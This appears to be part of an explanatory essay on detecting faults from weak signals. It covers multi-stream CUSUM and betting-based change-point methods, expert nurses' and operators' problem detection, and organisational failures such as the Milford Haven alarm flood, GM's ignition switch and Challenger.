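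Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduce the weight of streams that show little evidence. Their mixture procedure assumes that the fault affects each stream with some probability p₀. For every possible starting time, it works as follows:

1. Add up each stream's readings since that time and divide by the square root of their number. This gives a score U, which the procedure sets to zero if it is negative.
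2. Convert each U into ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(U²/2)).
3. Add the results over all streams.

The alarm goes off when the largest of these sums, over all starting times, passes a limit. With p₀ = 0.1, a stream with U = 1 contributes 0.06 and a stream with U = 4 contributes 5.7, about 90 times as much. Without the mixture, each stream would contribute U²/2, so the second would contribute only 16 times as much as the first.

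Xie and Siegmund compared the rules by simulating 100 streams, with a shift of 1 standard deviation in the affected streams and a false alarm about once every 5,000 readings. The "Largest single stream" rule in the table bases its alarm on the highest U across all streams and starting times.

| Affected streams | Largest single stream | Mei's sum of CUSUMs | Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
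| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The delays are averages over 500 simulated runs. The mixture has the shortest delay except when the fault affects a single stream, where it is only six readings slower than the best rule. In that case, Mei's rule takes more than twice as long as the largest-stream rule, even though Mei's rule is optimal in the limit for every subset of streams.

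In the simulations, the fault reaches all the affected streams at the same moment, which gives the mixture one advantage in the comparison. Mei's rule lets each stream have its own starting time. Xie and Siegmund point out that this could be useful when a fault reaches some sensors later than others, as heat spreading through a machine might.

The mixture also needs a value for p₀. Xie and Siegmund found that a value somewhat too high does less harm than one too low, and that running two mixtures together, one with a low p₀ and one with a high one, covers a wider range of faults. When two of 400 streams shifted by 1, the pair took 22.9 readings on average to detect the shift, compared with 27.1 for a single mixture. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) proposes a compromise that keeps Mei's sum but first filters out the streams that seem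 unaffected. It takes less computation than the mixture because each stream needs only a simple update per reading, whereas the mixture has to search over starting times.

### Tests by betting

CUSUM tables assume that the distribution of healthy data is known. An operator who has only a weaker description of normal behaviour can use a test by betting instead.

A monitor could start with 1 unit of play money and, before each reading, bet 38% of what it has that the reading will land above the healthy median. Each win multiplies the money by 1.38, and each loss multiplies it by 0.62. If the system is healthy, the chance of winning is one half whatever came before, so the bet is fair and the expected amount stays at 1. After an upward shift of half a standard deviation, the chance is 69%, and the money grows by about 8% per reading in the long run. Eight wins in a row multiply it by 13, the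 same factor as for the eight-in-a-row rule on control charts.

The amount of money is an example of an e-process. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines an e-process as a sequence of non-negative numbers, computed from the data as they arrive, whose expected value in a healthy system is at most 1 whenever one stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α in a healthy system is at most α. An operator who waits for 20 units before declaring a fault therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often they look or why they stop.

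An ordinary p-value does not protect against false alarms caused by repeated checking. If an operator recalculates it after each new batch of healthy data and stops the first time it falls below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is 19% after ten checks and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

The protection makes detection somewhat slower. After the shift, the bet on the median typically takes about 40 readings to reach 20 units. A bet using the full likelihood ratio would take about 24, but it is fair only if the healthy readings follow the assumed bell curve.

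A single sequence of bets is good for testing whether a system is faulty from the start, but bad for detecting a fault that begins later. While the system is healthy the money usually dwindles, and after 100 healthy readings the monitor typically has less than a thousandth of a unit left. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new sequence with a fresh unit at every reading and adding up the money from all of them:

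new total = (old total + 1) × factor

where the factor is what the latest bet paid per unit staked. Keeping only the most successful sequence instead of the sum gives a CUSUM, since the logarithm of the money then follows Page's rule.

If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1/α, the average time between false alarms is at least 1/α readings. One new unit is put in at each reading, and in a healthy system fair bets make no money on average. So at any stopping time, the expected total is at most the expected number of readings so far. The total is at least 1/α when the alarm goes off, so the average number of readings by then must also be at least 1/α.

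This is weaker than Ville's guarantee, because a monitor that runs for years will eventually raise a false alarm. Shin and colleagues show how to limit the chance of ever raising one by shrinking the starting stakes so that they add up to at most 1. Detection then takes longer, with a delay that typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the fault.

The general limit can also be stricter than necessary when the healthy distribution is known. For a CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5, 1/α = 737 would correspond to h = 13.2 instead of 8. False alarms would then come about once in 10,500 readings, far less often than required, and the detection delay would rise from 29 readings to about 50. When only the general limit is available, Shin and colleagues recommend the sum rather than the CUSUM version, because at the same limit the sum always detects the change at least as early.

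They also tried the method on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They defined the normal state as an average margin of −1 or worse and looked for an improvement to better than +1, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80 points. With a limit of 1,000, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned. This example illustrates the method but doesn't test it much, because it is a single series with a well-known turning point. Still, a standard CUSUM limit would be hard to justify for this series because the team's average varied from season to season.

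The average of several such totals carries the same guarantee, so a monitor that does not know the size of the fault can bet on several sizes at once. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes this as the method's way of handling an unknown fault. Splitting the money among ten sizes reduces the total by at most a factor of ten, which takes about 18 readings to make up when bets on the right size gain 0.125 per reading on the log scale. Totals from different streams can also be averaged, even when the streams share noise, provided that each bet is fair given the past of all the streams.

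### Slow drift

Many faults grow gradually, as a bearing wears or a filter clogs. If the shift increases by c standard deviations per reading, the information accumulated after t readings is about c²t³/6. Setting this equal to ln γ gives

t ≈ (6 ln γ / c²)^(1/3)

For γ = 737 and c = 0.01 this is about 73 readings, and for c = 0.001 about 340. A fault that grows ten times more slowly takes less than five times as long to detect, and is less than half as large when the alarm goes off (0.34 standard deviations instead of 0.73). Like the formula for sudden shifts, this one is only approximate at ordinary false alarm rates.

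Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, adapt the mixture procedure to detect a change of slope, rather than a sudden step, in an unknown subset of streams. The rate of change can also be unknown.

### Daily cycles and correlated readings

Normal changes in a healthy system can also trigger alarms. If a server's load is half a standard deviation above its overall mean from noon to midnight and equally far below it from midnight to noon, the CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 will raise an alarm about every 29 readings during the busy half of the day. At one reading a minute, that is about 25 false alarms a day.

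Even without a cycle, successive readings are often alike, and the CUSUM adds up their shared noise. In Bourazas's figures, a chart designed for one false alarm in 200 readings gives one in 38 when each reading retains half of the previous one's deviation from the mean.

The standard remedy is to predict each reading from a model of the healthy system and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors. For a daily cycle, the prediction might be the average at the same hour over previous weeks. This restores the intended false alarm rate if the model is right. But a model that predicts from the previous reading also predicts part of the fault. If half of each deviation carries over to the next reading, a lasting shift of δ produces an error of δ at the first reading and only δ/2 at every later one. The errors vary less than the readings do, which partly compensates, but each later reading still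 gives only a third of the information that the same shift would give in independent readings.

### A baseline that absorbs the fault

The same thing happens more severely when the monitor keeps updating its baseline. Suppose it compares each reading with the average of the previous W readings. After a sudden shift, that average rises until it matches the new level W readings later, and the deviation disappears although the fault is still there. For the CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 and a shift of 0.5, the deviation stays above k for only the first W/2 readings, during which C rises by about W/16 on average. If W is less than about 128, C will usually fall back to zero without reaching the limit.

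Slow drift is even harder to detect with a moving average. An average over W readings lags behind a steady drift by about W/2 readings. If the drift is c standard deviations per reading, the deviation from the average never exceeds about cW/2, no matter how long the fault continues. With c = 0.001 and W = 100, that limit is 0.05 standard deviations.

A fixed baseline avoids this but has to be accurate. The average of 100 healthy readings has a standard error of 0.1. If the baseline is too low by that amount, the CUSUM in this example gives a false alarm about every 264 readings instead of every 737. A fixed baseline also goes out of date when the system changes for legitimate reasons. As a compromise, an operator can leave a gap between the baseline period and the readings under test, or stop updating the baseline whenever C stays above zero for long. Both methods help more with sudden faults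 than with slow ones.

Faults can also get into the baseline before monitoring starts. If 10% of the baseline readings come from an earlier episode that raised them by 5 standard deviations, the estimated mean rises by 0.5 standard deviations and the estimated standard deviation by 80%. A threshold set 3 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is then 5.9 true standard deviations above the true mean. When the fault returns, this threshold detects only 18% of the faulty readings, compared with 97.7% for a clean baseline. If the fault was present for the whole baseline period, comparing new readings with that period cannot reveal it.

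For cases where the baseline is uncertain, Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, fixes the detection delay for a given faulty distribution and then tries to make false alarms as rare as possible. Theorists usually do the reverse, fixing the false alarm rate for one healthy distribution and minimising the delay. Mei's formulation makes sense when the operator knows what fault would be intolerable but not exactly what normal looks like.

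Another option is to define normal as a limit instead of estimating it, as Shin and colleagues did with the Cavaliers' margin of −1. The average can then drift on the healthy side of the limit without invalidating the guarantee, and a fault can't move the limit, however slowly it grows. But a small fault may never push a healthy stream past the limit. If a pump normally runs at 60 degrees and the limit is 70, the monitor won't detect a fault that warms the pump by 3 degrees, however many readings it adds up.

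## How does an experienced operator recognise a fault from small symptoms?

Someone has to choose the data stream, the normal mean and the size of shift worth detecting before a CUSUM can start adding up deviations. Nurses, pilots and control room operators make similar choices in their heads, often while the situation is changing. Researchers disagree about whether the rest of what they do resembles a CUSUM.

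In 1986 the management scholar Cowan proposed a model in which people compare what they observe with what they want, and the discrepancies accumulate, at first without attracting attention. When the discrepancies pass a threshold, people notice them and decide whether the situation is a problem. Cowan built the model on earlier theory and did not analyse cases in which people had detected real problems.

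Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004), in *Problem detection*, analysed such cases and concluded that the model leaves out the hardest step, which is noticing a discrepancy before adding it to others. In most of their cases this took expertise. They also think that people compare what they observe with what they expect, which may have little to do with what they want. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US Navy commander received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew, but noticed that no other ship was sending messages about a missile. He could recognise this as a discrepancy only because he knew that every ship nearby should have detected one and reported it. He correctly decided that the report was probably wrong.

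### Two nurses and one baby

The paper's main example comes from an interview with a neonatal intensive care nurse. She was supervising a new colleague who had nearly finished her orientation and was already doing most of the care herself. Towards the end of a shift, the experienced nurse walked past an incubator and noticed that the baby's colour was off, his skin was blotchy and his belly was slightly rounded. His chart showed an unstable temperature, and his heel was still bleeding several minutes after being pricked for a blood test. When she asked the trainee how the baby was doing, the trainee said he seemed kind of sleepy.

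The experienced nurse fetched the doctor immediately and told him they were in big trouble with this baby. The doctor started antibiotics and ordered cultures, laboratory tests for infection. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The trainee had seen the temperature fall over four readings and had turned up the incubator because she thought the baby was getting cold. The experienced nurse considered the same readings together with the baby's skin, sleepiness and bleeding, and concluded that the baby was getting sick. The extra heat could also have hidden the falling temperature, since it warms a baby whatever the cause.

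The nurse had half a dozen signs by the time she called the doctor, so she seems to have detected the problem by accumulating them. Klein and colleagues disagree, saying that she detected it at first glance and looked for the other signs because of it. But elsewhere in the paper they say that the blotchy skin only made her more alert, and that she had to connect it with other symptoms before she detected the problem. Her own account fits either version, because she was worried at a glance but called the doctor only after she had checked the chart and the heel and questioned the trainee. The dispute is therefore partly about whether "detection" means the first worry or the decision to act.

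### Frames

Klein and colleagues explain the difference between the two nurses with their data/frame model. A frame is an operator's account of the situation. People build a frame from the first data they have, then use it to decide which other data matter and what those data mean. A nurse whose frame is "the baby is cold" can explain four low temperature readings but has no reason to look at the heel.

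A person with a frame, or account of events, can add detail to it, compare it with another, or preserve it by explaining away whatever does not fit. They can also question it and eventually replace it. Klein and colleagues treat problem detection as the questioning stage, when a person first suspects that their frame is incomplete or wrong.

Sometimes a single observation is enough. In a naval exercise, the crew of a cruiser expected a raid by about 40 aircraft, so they assumed the first six to approach were its leading group. They sent four aircraft to intercept the six, which were all out of the exercise before more than 30 others appeared from a different direction. It was then obvious on the radar that the first six had been a diversion, but the crew had discovered the main raid too late to intercept it at a safe distance.

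Subtle cues are more puzzling because blotchy skin is a symptom only to someone already considering that the baby may be ill, yet in this case the skin was what raised the possibility. Klein and colleagues relate this to Höffding's 1889 question of how one can recognise a thing before knowing what it is. They suggest that noticing a subtle cue and reframing the situation may be one mental act.

That claim is hard to test, because an experiment cannot show which of two things came first if they are the same thing. A related claim is easier to test. Klein and colleagues think the trainee could have told normal skin from abnormal skin but lacked an alternative explanation of the baby's condition. Researchers could test this by showing trainees photographs and asking them only to sort the skin colours. If trainees sort them as well as experienced nurses do, a better display of the same data would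 not have helped this trainee much, but learning what early sepsis looks like might have.

### Expertise, stance and attention

An expert knows which symptoms tend to occur together and how far to trust each sensor. Another nurse in the interviews received a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky. A test strip put the baby's blood sugar between 45 and 90, above the critical level of 45. She doubted the reading because the baby seemed to have low blood sugar, which is more common in large babies. She repeated the test several times, wondering whether the strips were bad or she had washed them with hot water instead of cold. Finally she asked someone from the laboratory to run a proper test, and the result was 25.

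This nurse explained away data that contradicted her frame, as people do when they cling to a wrong one. The incident reads as a story about skill because she turned out to be right. Apart from the outcome, the difference between her and someone making an error is that she asked for an independent measurement that could have proved her wrong.

Stance is a person's general attitude to the situation, ranging from denial that anything could go wrong to overreaction to every passing signal. Skilled weather forecasters come to work looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather they will need to watch closely. Less skilled forecasters more often try only to make the best estimate. In half of the neonatal incidents that Klein and colleagues reviewed, the nurses were already on the alert. A suspicious stance works partly like a lower threshold, but it also leads people to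 collect more data.

Expertise and stance both affect what people pay attention to. People can miss something directly in front of them if they don't expect it or if it has no bearing on their task, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Paying attention can also take time. A surgeon who stops to run a test prolongs the operation, so part of the skill is knowing which measurements are worth the delay.

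### What the interviews can support

Klein and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier projects that had interviewed people including 19 neonatal nurses, 37 weather forecasters and 26 fire commanders. They added eight new interviews, five about wildland fires and three about gallbladder surgery through small incisions. The interviewers used the critical decision method, in which the interviewee first recounts a difficult incident. The interviewer then goes back through it to establish a timeline, the key decisions and the information available for each, and finally asks hypothetical questions to explore the person's thinking further.

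This method is good for finding out what experts look at, but it can't show how often they detect problems in each way. Klein and colleagues did not code the incidents or count them by type, and they chose mostly incidents with subtle cues. They write that none of their cases fit a framework of accumulating discrepancies, but given how they chose the cases, that is weak evidence that accumulation is rare. They also mention incidents in which several different anomalies together made someone suspicious. They concede that these are consistent with Cowan's model, though they think it mattered more that the anomalies fitted a pattern.

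Memory is another problem. The nurse knew how the story ended when she told it, and that knowledge may have made her first glance seem more certain than it was. Klein and colleagues accept that such accounts can be distorted and use them only as a source of hypotheses. The interviews also provide no count of the babies who looked wrong to an experienced nurse and were perfectly healthy. Without it, nobody can calculate the false alarm rate of an expert's glance. (A later section describes a trial that did measure outcomes, for a monitor that gave neonatal staff a combined score.)

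Written incident reports often contain even less. In a talk about the paper for software engineers, Allspaw (2018) quoted a report that an engineer "noticed anomalies" on a dashboard at 12:40 pm. Such a report gives the time of detection, but not what the engineer had expected to see or had dismissed earlier that morning.

### Explaining anomalies away

Researchers who studied anaesthesia described a pattern they called "going sour", in which the patient slowly deteriorates but nobody reacts because no single symptom is alarming. On Cowan's account, the discrepancies should eventually pass the threshold, but they may never do so if people explain each one separately as it appears, which is like resetting a CUSUM to zero after every reading.

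It can be reasonable to explain away each symptom separately but not all of them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four signs occurs in 20% of healthy babies and 80% of sick ones, independently of the others, and that one baby in 1,000 is sick. A baby with one sign has a 0.4% chance of being sick, so an innocent explanation is nearly always right. But all four signs occur together in only 0.16% of healthy babies and 41% of sick ones. A baby with all four therefore has a 20% chance of being sick, which a nurse would miss by dismissing the signs one at a time.

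People can hold on to a frame for a surprisingly long time. De Keyser and Woods, whose 1993 work Klein and colleagues summarise, studied operators in real and simulated emergencies in settings such as nuclear power plants and steel mills. The operators' first assessment was usually correct, or at least plausible, given the evidence they had at the time. They went wrong by keeping it as the evidence changed, a failure called fixation. Klein and colleagues suspect that experts may be especially prone to fixation because they are better at explaining away data that don't fit. The person who found the problem had often just arrived and had no earlier assessment to defend, which is one reason teams matter.

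Klein and colleagues therefore predict that conclusive evidence against a frame, which they call a framebreaker, would have less effect if it came after a series of minor anomalies that people could explain away. Each explanation would increase people's commitment to the frame, until at some point they suddenly abandoned it.

Someone who accumulated evidence would do the opposite. In the example above, suppose the framebreaker is a reading that multiplies the odds of sickness by 1,000. It raises the chance that the baby is sick from 0.1% to 50% if there were no earlier signs, and from 20% to 99.6% if it follows the four small signs.

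The predicted effect could still arise without stubbornness if people carry an explanation over to later evidence. Suppose a working instrument gives a certain reading for 50% of sick babies and 0.05% of healthy ones, while a broken instrument gives it for 20% of both. A nurse who has blamed earlier anomalies on the instrument, and now thinks it has an even chance of being broken, should multiply the odds that the baby is sick by only about 3.5, instead of the 1,000 she would use if she knew the instrument worked. Her reasoning about the new reading is correct, so any mistake was in blaming the instrument earlier without checking it.

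Several experiments bear on parts of this prediction. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*, doctors treated emergencies in a computer simulation of a patient. All the experienced anaesthesiologists recognised a breathing tube in the gullet, which causes a clear lack of carbon dioxide in the exhaled breath. Only 40% of all subjects diagnosed anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction whose signs, such as falling blood pressure, have many other possible causes during an operation. Across the emergencies, 63% of subjects made fixation errors or failed to revise a plan despite inconsistent cues. This figure does not separate subjects who had explained away earlier anomalies from those who had not noticed any.

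Psychologists have studied a simpler kind of wrong frame in misleading sentences called garden-path sentences. In "While the nurse washed the baby slept", most people first take the baby to be what the nurse washed, and have to revise that when they reach "slept". In five experiments by Christianson et al. (2001), readers sometimes kept part of the wrong reading while constructing part of the right one. Whether they fully revised it depended on how long the ambiguous stretch was and how plausible the final meaning was. Slattery et al. (2013) used eye tracking to test whether this happens because readers fail to build the correct structure or because they build it without fully erasing the old one. An operator with the second problem could accept a new diagnosis and still act partly on the old one.

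These experiments only distantly resemble work in a control room. Reading a sentence takes seconds, and misreading it has no serious consequences. More importantly, the words in the ambiguous stretch fit the wrong reading, whereas Klein and colleagues' prediction concerns anomalies that mildly contradict the wrong frame. A direct test could present two groups of operators with the same framebreaker at the same moment in a simulator, after only one group had seen minor anomalies with plausible innocent explanations. The group that saw the anomalies should abandon the wrong frame sooner if Cowan is right, and later if Klein and colleagues are right. The experimenters would also have to ask what the operators made of the anomalies at the time, because the predicted delay should appear only in those who explained them away.

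### A plant where something is always broken

Explaining anomalies away is also a large and necessary part of an operator's work. Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, studied operators at two plants during normal running. They found that the difficulty was working out which of many abnormal signs in a noisy background were worth pursuing, and seldom detecting a subtle sign against a quiet one.

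*Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), apparently an earlier paper on the same study, reports that it involved 27 operators and more than 200 hours of observation and interviews. Roth writes in *Finishing the Interface Design* that both plants were in Canada, and that one had an older control room with almost only analogue instruments while the other had somewhat more computer technology.

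Su and Yurcik (2005), in *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks*, summarise why the background was so noisy. Some component or instrument was always missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair. The same alarm could go off because a component had failed or because someone was repairing it, so operators spent much of their time filtering alarms. Many of the failures posed no danger, but the staff could not repair them until the next shutdown. An operator therefore had to compare the readings with those expected from a plant with its current defects, not from one in perfect order. The total number of discrepancies from the design would always have exceeded a fixed threshold.

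Operators kept track of the defects through logs, conversations at shift changes and walks through the plant. They also adapted the control room to suit the work, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They reduced meaningless changes on the displays, set up indicators or alarms that the designers had not provided, and left themselves visible reminders. Roth concludes that monitoring a plant is closer to solving problems than to waiting for a rare signal. Observation and interviews are good evidence that operators use these methods, but they don't show how detection rates differ with and without them.

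Known defects can lead operators to miss a new fault, as can a baseline that includes the fault's readings. Operators who know that a valve's sensor reads high will probably disregard a high reading caused by a fault in the valve. Klein and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems with several faults at once, where people attribute every symptom to the first fault they find and overlook a second that may be more serious.

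### Accumulation within a frame

The two accounts are largely compatible, because an operator who adds up discrepancies needs a frame that gives an expected value for each reading and some idea of which readings belong together. Knowing which direction a fault would push each reading also helps, which is why the plain sum detected the dense fault much more often than the sum of squares did. Knowing the pattern of sepsis could plausibly give an experienced nurse the same kind of advantage over a trainee who looks at the same signs, though nobody has measured this in nurses.

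Accumulating evidence can also persuade someone to change frames. One nurse cared every night for a baby born about 15 weeks early. When he was two or three days old, she noticed fine tremors on one side of his body and told the charge nurse she thought he was having seizures, but the doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors were stronger and more frequent, and his oxygen level fell with each one. He also made slight tongue movements that looked like sucking, a reflex that babies that premature do not normally have. By the third night she had convinced one of the doctors, and tests showed severe bleeding in the brain. After treatment the seizures stopped, and he eventually went home without lasting damage. The nurse had changed frames on the first night because of one symptom. The doctor changed his after three nights of accumulating evidence, which is much closer to what Cowan described,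 though by then he also had the nurse's explanation to consider.

The main disagreement is over anomalies that someone has already explained away. A pure accumulation model still counts them towards the threshold, whereas Klein and colleagues expect them to strengthen the wrong frame. Some of the people they interviewed limit this risk by setting a time limit. One wildland firefighter said that when things go more slowly than expected, "I set an egg timer in my mind", and he withdraws if conditions keep deteriorating. A surgeon gives the team another five minutes to identify a duct before switching to open surgery. Both set the limit before they know what will happen next, so a plausible explanation for the next small anomaly is not enough to extend it.

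## Why do control rooms and organisations miss signs that someone has seen?

The nurse who noticed a premature baby's tremors on the first night did not convince a doctor until the third. David Snowden, a consultant who worked on weak signals with Gary Klein in Singapore, distinguishes seeing a signal from attending to it and acting on it. Cognitive Edge's *Weak signal detection* (2015) describes how people may never see the data, may see them but think them trivial, or may take them seriously but fail to get anyone to act. Official inquiries into accidents describe many signals that a person or an instrument had recorded in time.

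### Alarm floods

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm upset several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. For about five hours, operators tried to keep one of the units running. A vessel's outlet valve had shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel with no way out, until it overflowed into the flare system, which burns off surplus gas, and broke a pipe there. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

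In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system classed 87% of its alarms as high priority, so the priorities gave them little help in choosing which to read. If each operator could deal with one alarm a minute, together they would have dealt with 22 of the 275. If three of the alarms pointed to the blocked vessel and the operators picked at random, they would have had a 22% chance of reaching at least one of the three.

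The flood of alarms made diagnosis harder, though by then it was obvious that something was wrong. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings, along with control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process. A display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have shown that it was filling, even though the valve's indicator was wrong.

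The industry has since agreed on rough limits. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, recommends an average of at most one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists these alongside similar limits from IEC 62682, an international standard. Another IChemE document, based on EEMUA and the American standard ISA-18.2, defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

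| Situation | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA 191's limit for steady operation | 1 |
| About the maximum manageable, according to ISA | 2 |
| Very likely too demanding, according to ISA | more than 5 |
| Alarm flood | more than 10 |
| One 12-hour shift at an Esso plant | 118 |
| Last 11 minutes at Milford Haven | 250 |

The figures from ISA, the International Society of Automation, are long-run averages per hour. ISA notes that not everyone agrees with them and that the right number depends on the process and on how complicated the response is. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering justifies them by the steps an operator has to complete for each alarm. It adds that an operator might be able to keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple. The limits are therefore estimates of workload, and a plant that meets them may still have alarms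 that don't help anyone find a fault.

Many plants have far exceeded them. The Esso figure in the table comes from Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, which quotes an account of company investigators who counted 8,500 alarms in one shift. The standards did not end the problem. After a gas well blowout killed five workers in Oklahoma in January 2018, the US Chemical Safety Board named poor alarm management as a contributing factor, according to the safety consultancy exida. The failings included the lack of state-based alarms, whose settings change with what the equipment is doing.

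Reducing the number of alarms creates a difficulty for weak signals. IChemE defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act, and a weak signal by itself seldom does. An engineer who follows the definition will rightly delete the alarms on small deviations. The readings behind them then have to go somewhere else, such as a trend display or a CUSUM, or the plant will have cured the flood by discarding the signals it might have combined. (A later section describes software that groups the alarms of one fault.)

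### Divided knowledge

General Motors had far more time than the operators at Milford Haven. In some of its small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, the ignition switch turned so easily that a driver's knee could knock it from "run" to "accessory", which stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags. GM engineers were discussing the stalls in 2004, but the company did not recall the cars until 2014. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes the finding that GM had identified at least 54 frontal crashes, with more than a dozen deaths, in which the airbags may have failed because of the switch.

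GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long. He found that the people responsible for fixing the switch did not know that a stall disabled the airbags, and that they classed the fault as an inconvenience to customers. In a passage of his report quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, Valukas explains that GM staff generally did not regard a stall in a moving car as a safety problem, because the driver could still steer to the side of the road. That was at least arguable given what they knew, but it was clearly wrong because a stall also disabled the airbags.

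One of the company's committees for changes to cars in production was meant to catch this kind of mistake. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that the Vehicle and Process Integration Review brought together engineers from different vehicle systems, who were supposed to recognise when a problem in one part affected other functions. Engineers presented possible fixes for the switch to two committees in November 2004, but neither presentation led to action. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes pressure to keep costs down, reluctance to report problems upwards, and the "GM nod", in which everyone agrees to a plan and then does nothing. The missing knowledge about airbags was therefore probably not the only reason for the delay.

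Other GM staff had the other half of the pattern. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, they began noticing in 2007 that airbags in the Cobalt were failing to deploy. A marked difference in the accident data before and after model year 2008 was a good clue to the cause. But the engineer who had approved the original switch had authorised a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number. Investigators who looked up the part would have concluded that every model year had the same switch, so they spent years trying to explain the difference in the data.

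Outsiders made the connection much sooner. Keith Young of the Wisconsin State Patrol investigated a Cobalt crash in 2006 that had killed two teenagers, and found the ignition in the accessory position and the airbags undeployed. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that he also found five complaints to the government about Cobalts stalling while being driven. In three of them, the driver's leg had touched the key or its chain. He found a GM bulletin to dealers describing the switch problem too, and concluded that the switch had slipped before the crash and disabled the airbags. A team from Indiana University reached the same conclusion in 2007. GM had a copy of Young's report in its files that year, but the engineers investigating the switch apparently hadn't read it.

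Young had all the data in one place, though it was no better than GM's. He also started from a wreck with a switch in the wrong position and airbags that had not deployed, so it was hard to avoid asking how the two were related. An engineer reading stall complaints would have had no particular reason to ask about airbags.

The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objects that Valukas ignored 2,004 death and injury claims about the recalled cars that GM itself had reported to the regulator. It also objects that he accepted GM's view of the fault as an airbag defect, when stalling alone had led to more than 300 safety recalls. If the statement is right about stalling, GM's engineers didn't need to know about the airbags to recognise a danger. The number of claims is harder to interpret, because people are injured in cars for many reasons. It would be evidence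 about the switch only if compared with the number for similar cars.

### Teams with the information in the room

People in the same meeting may still fail to combine what they know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", problems in which each member of a group receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and only all the facts together point to the right answer. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with the facts divided among them were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts. The groups with divided facts spent much of their discussion on what everyone already knew.

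In *A sensemaking experiment* (2007), Snowden, Klein, Chew and Teh described work in Singapore. Its purpose was to find out which ways of making sense of a situation improve weak signal detection, according to a Cynefin Co post by Snowden. In The Cynefin Co's *Sorry David I don’t read anything apart from stories…*, he reports that two methods increased detection in controlled experiments with Klein for the Singapore Army. The first was narrative, which in Snowden's methods means collecting many short accounts of events and looking for patterns in them. The second was ritual dissent, in which a speaker presents a conclusion to another group and then listens without replying while they attack it.

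Klein (2018), in *Challenges for Engaging in Anticipatory Thinking*, draws a less optimistic lesson from the same study, listing it among examples of organisations suppressing an insight, alongside Stalin's dismissal of signs that Hitler was about to attack. The two descriptions are compatible, since ritual dissent would help most in a team whose members keep their doubts to themselves. But neither summary includes the number of teams or the size of the improvement, so they are weak evidence for any particular technique. The most informative measurement would compare what members write down privately with what their team concludes. It would show whether a team that missed a signal needs better observers, because nobody wrote the signal down, or a better way of running meetings, because somebody did.

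### Normalisation of deviance

Sometimes everyone concerned knows about a signal but no longer worries about it. In an example from Control Global's process control column *Listen to weak signals* (2019), a boiler starts losing temperature and using more fuel, and the staff put it down to the operator on duty, who "always struggles" with the controls. The previous section described how individuals explain signals away like this. When colleagues repeat such an explanation for months, the staff come to regard the problem as normal.

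The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, and the original design did not allow for any hot-gas damage to them. Engineers found the first damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that the ring could lose much more material and still seal, and recommended flying again. Later flights brought more damage, and each time engineers did a similar analysis and judged it acceptable. By 1985 gas had burned through a primary ring and damaged the backup behind it.

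Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the safety rules, which required them to analyse every anomaly and justify the next flight. Earlier accounts had blamed managers for breaking those rules under pressure to launch. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers went wrong by letting each accepted anomaly widen the range of what they expected. Nobody was comparing the latest flight with the design, which allowed no damage, so the error closely resembles that of a moving average that absorbs a slow drift.

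The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. They wanted the joints to be no colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. But their data showed damage on flights at 75°F as well as 53°F, and their managers were not convinced that temperature mattered. The presidential commission on the accident later added the flights with no damage, which the engineers had left out. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

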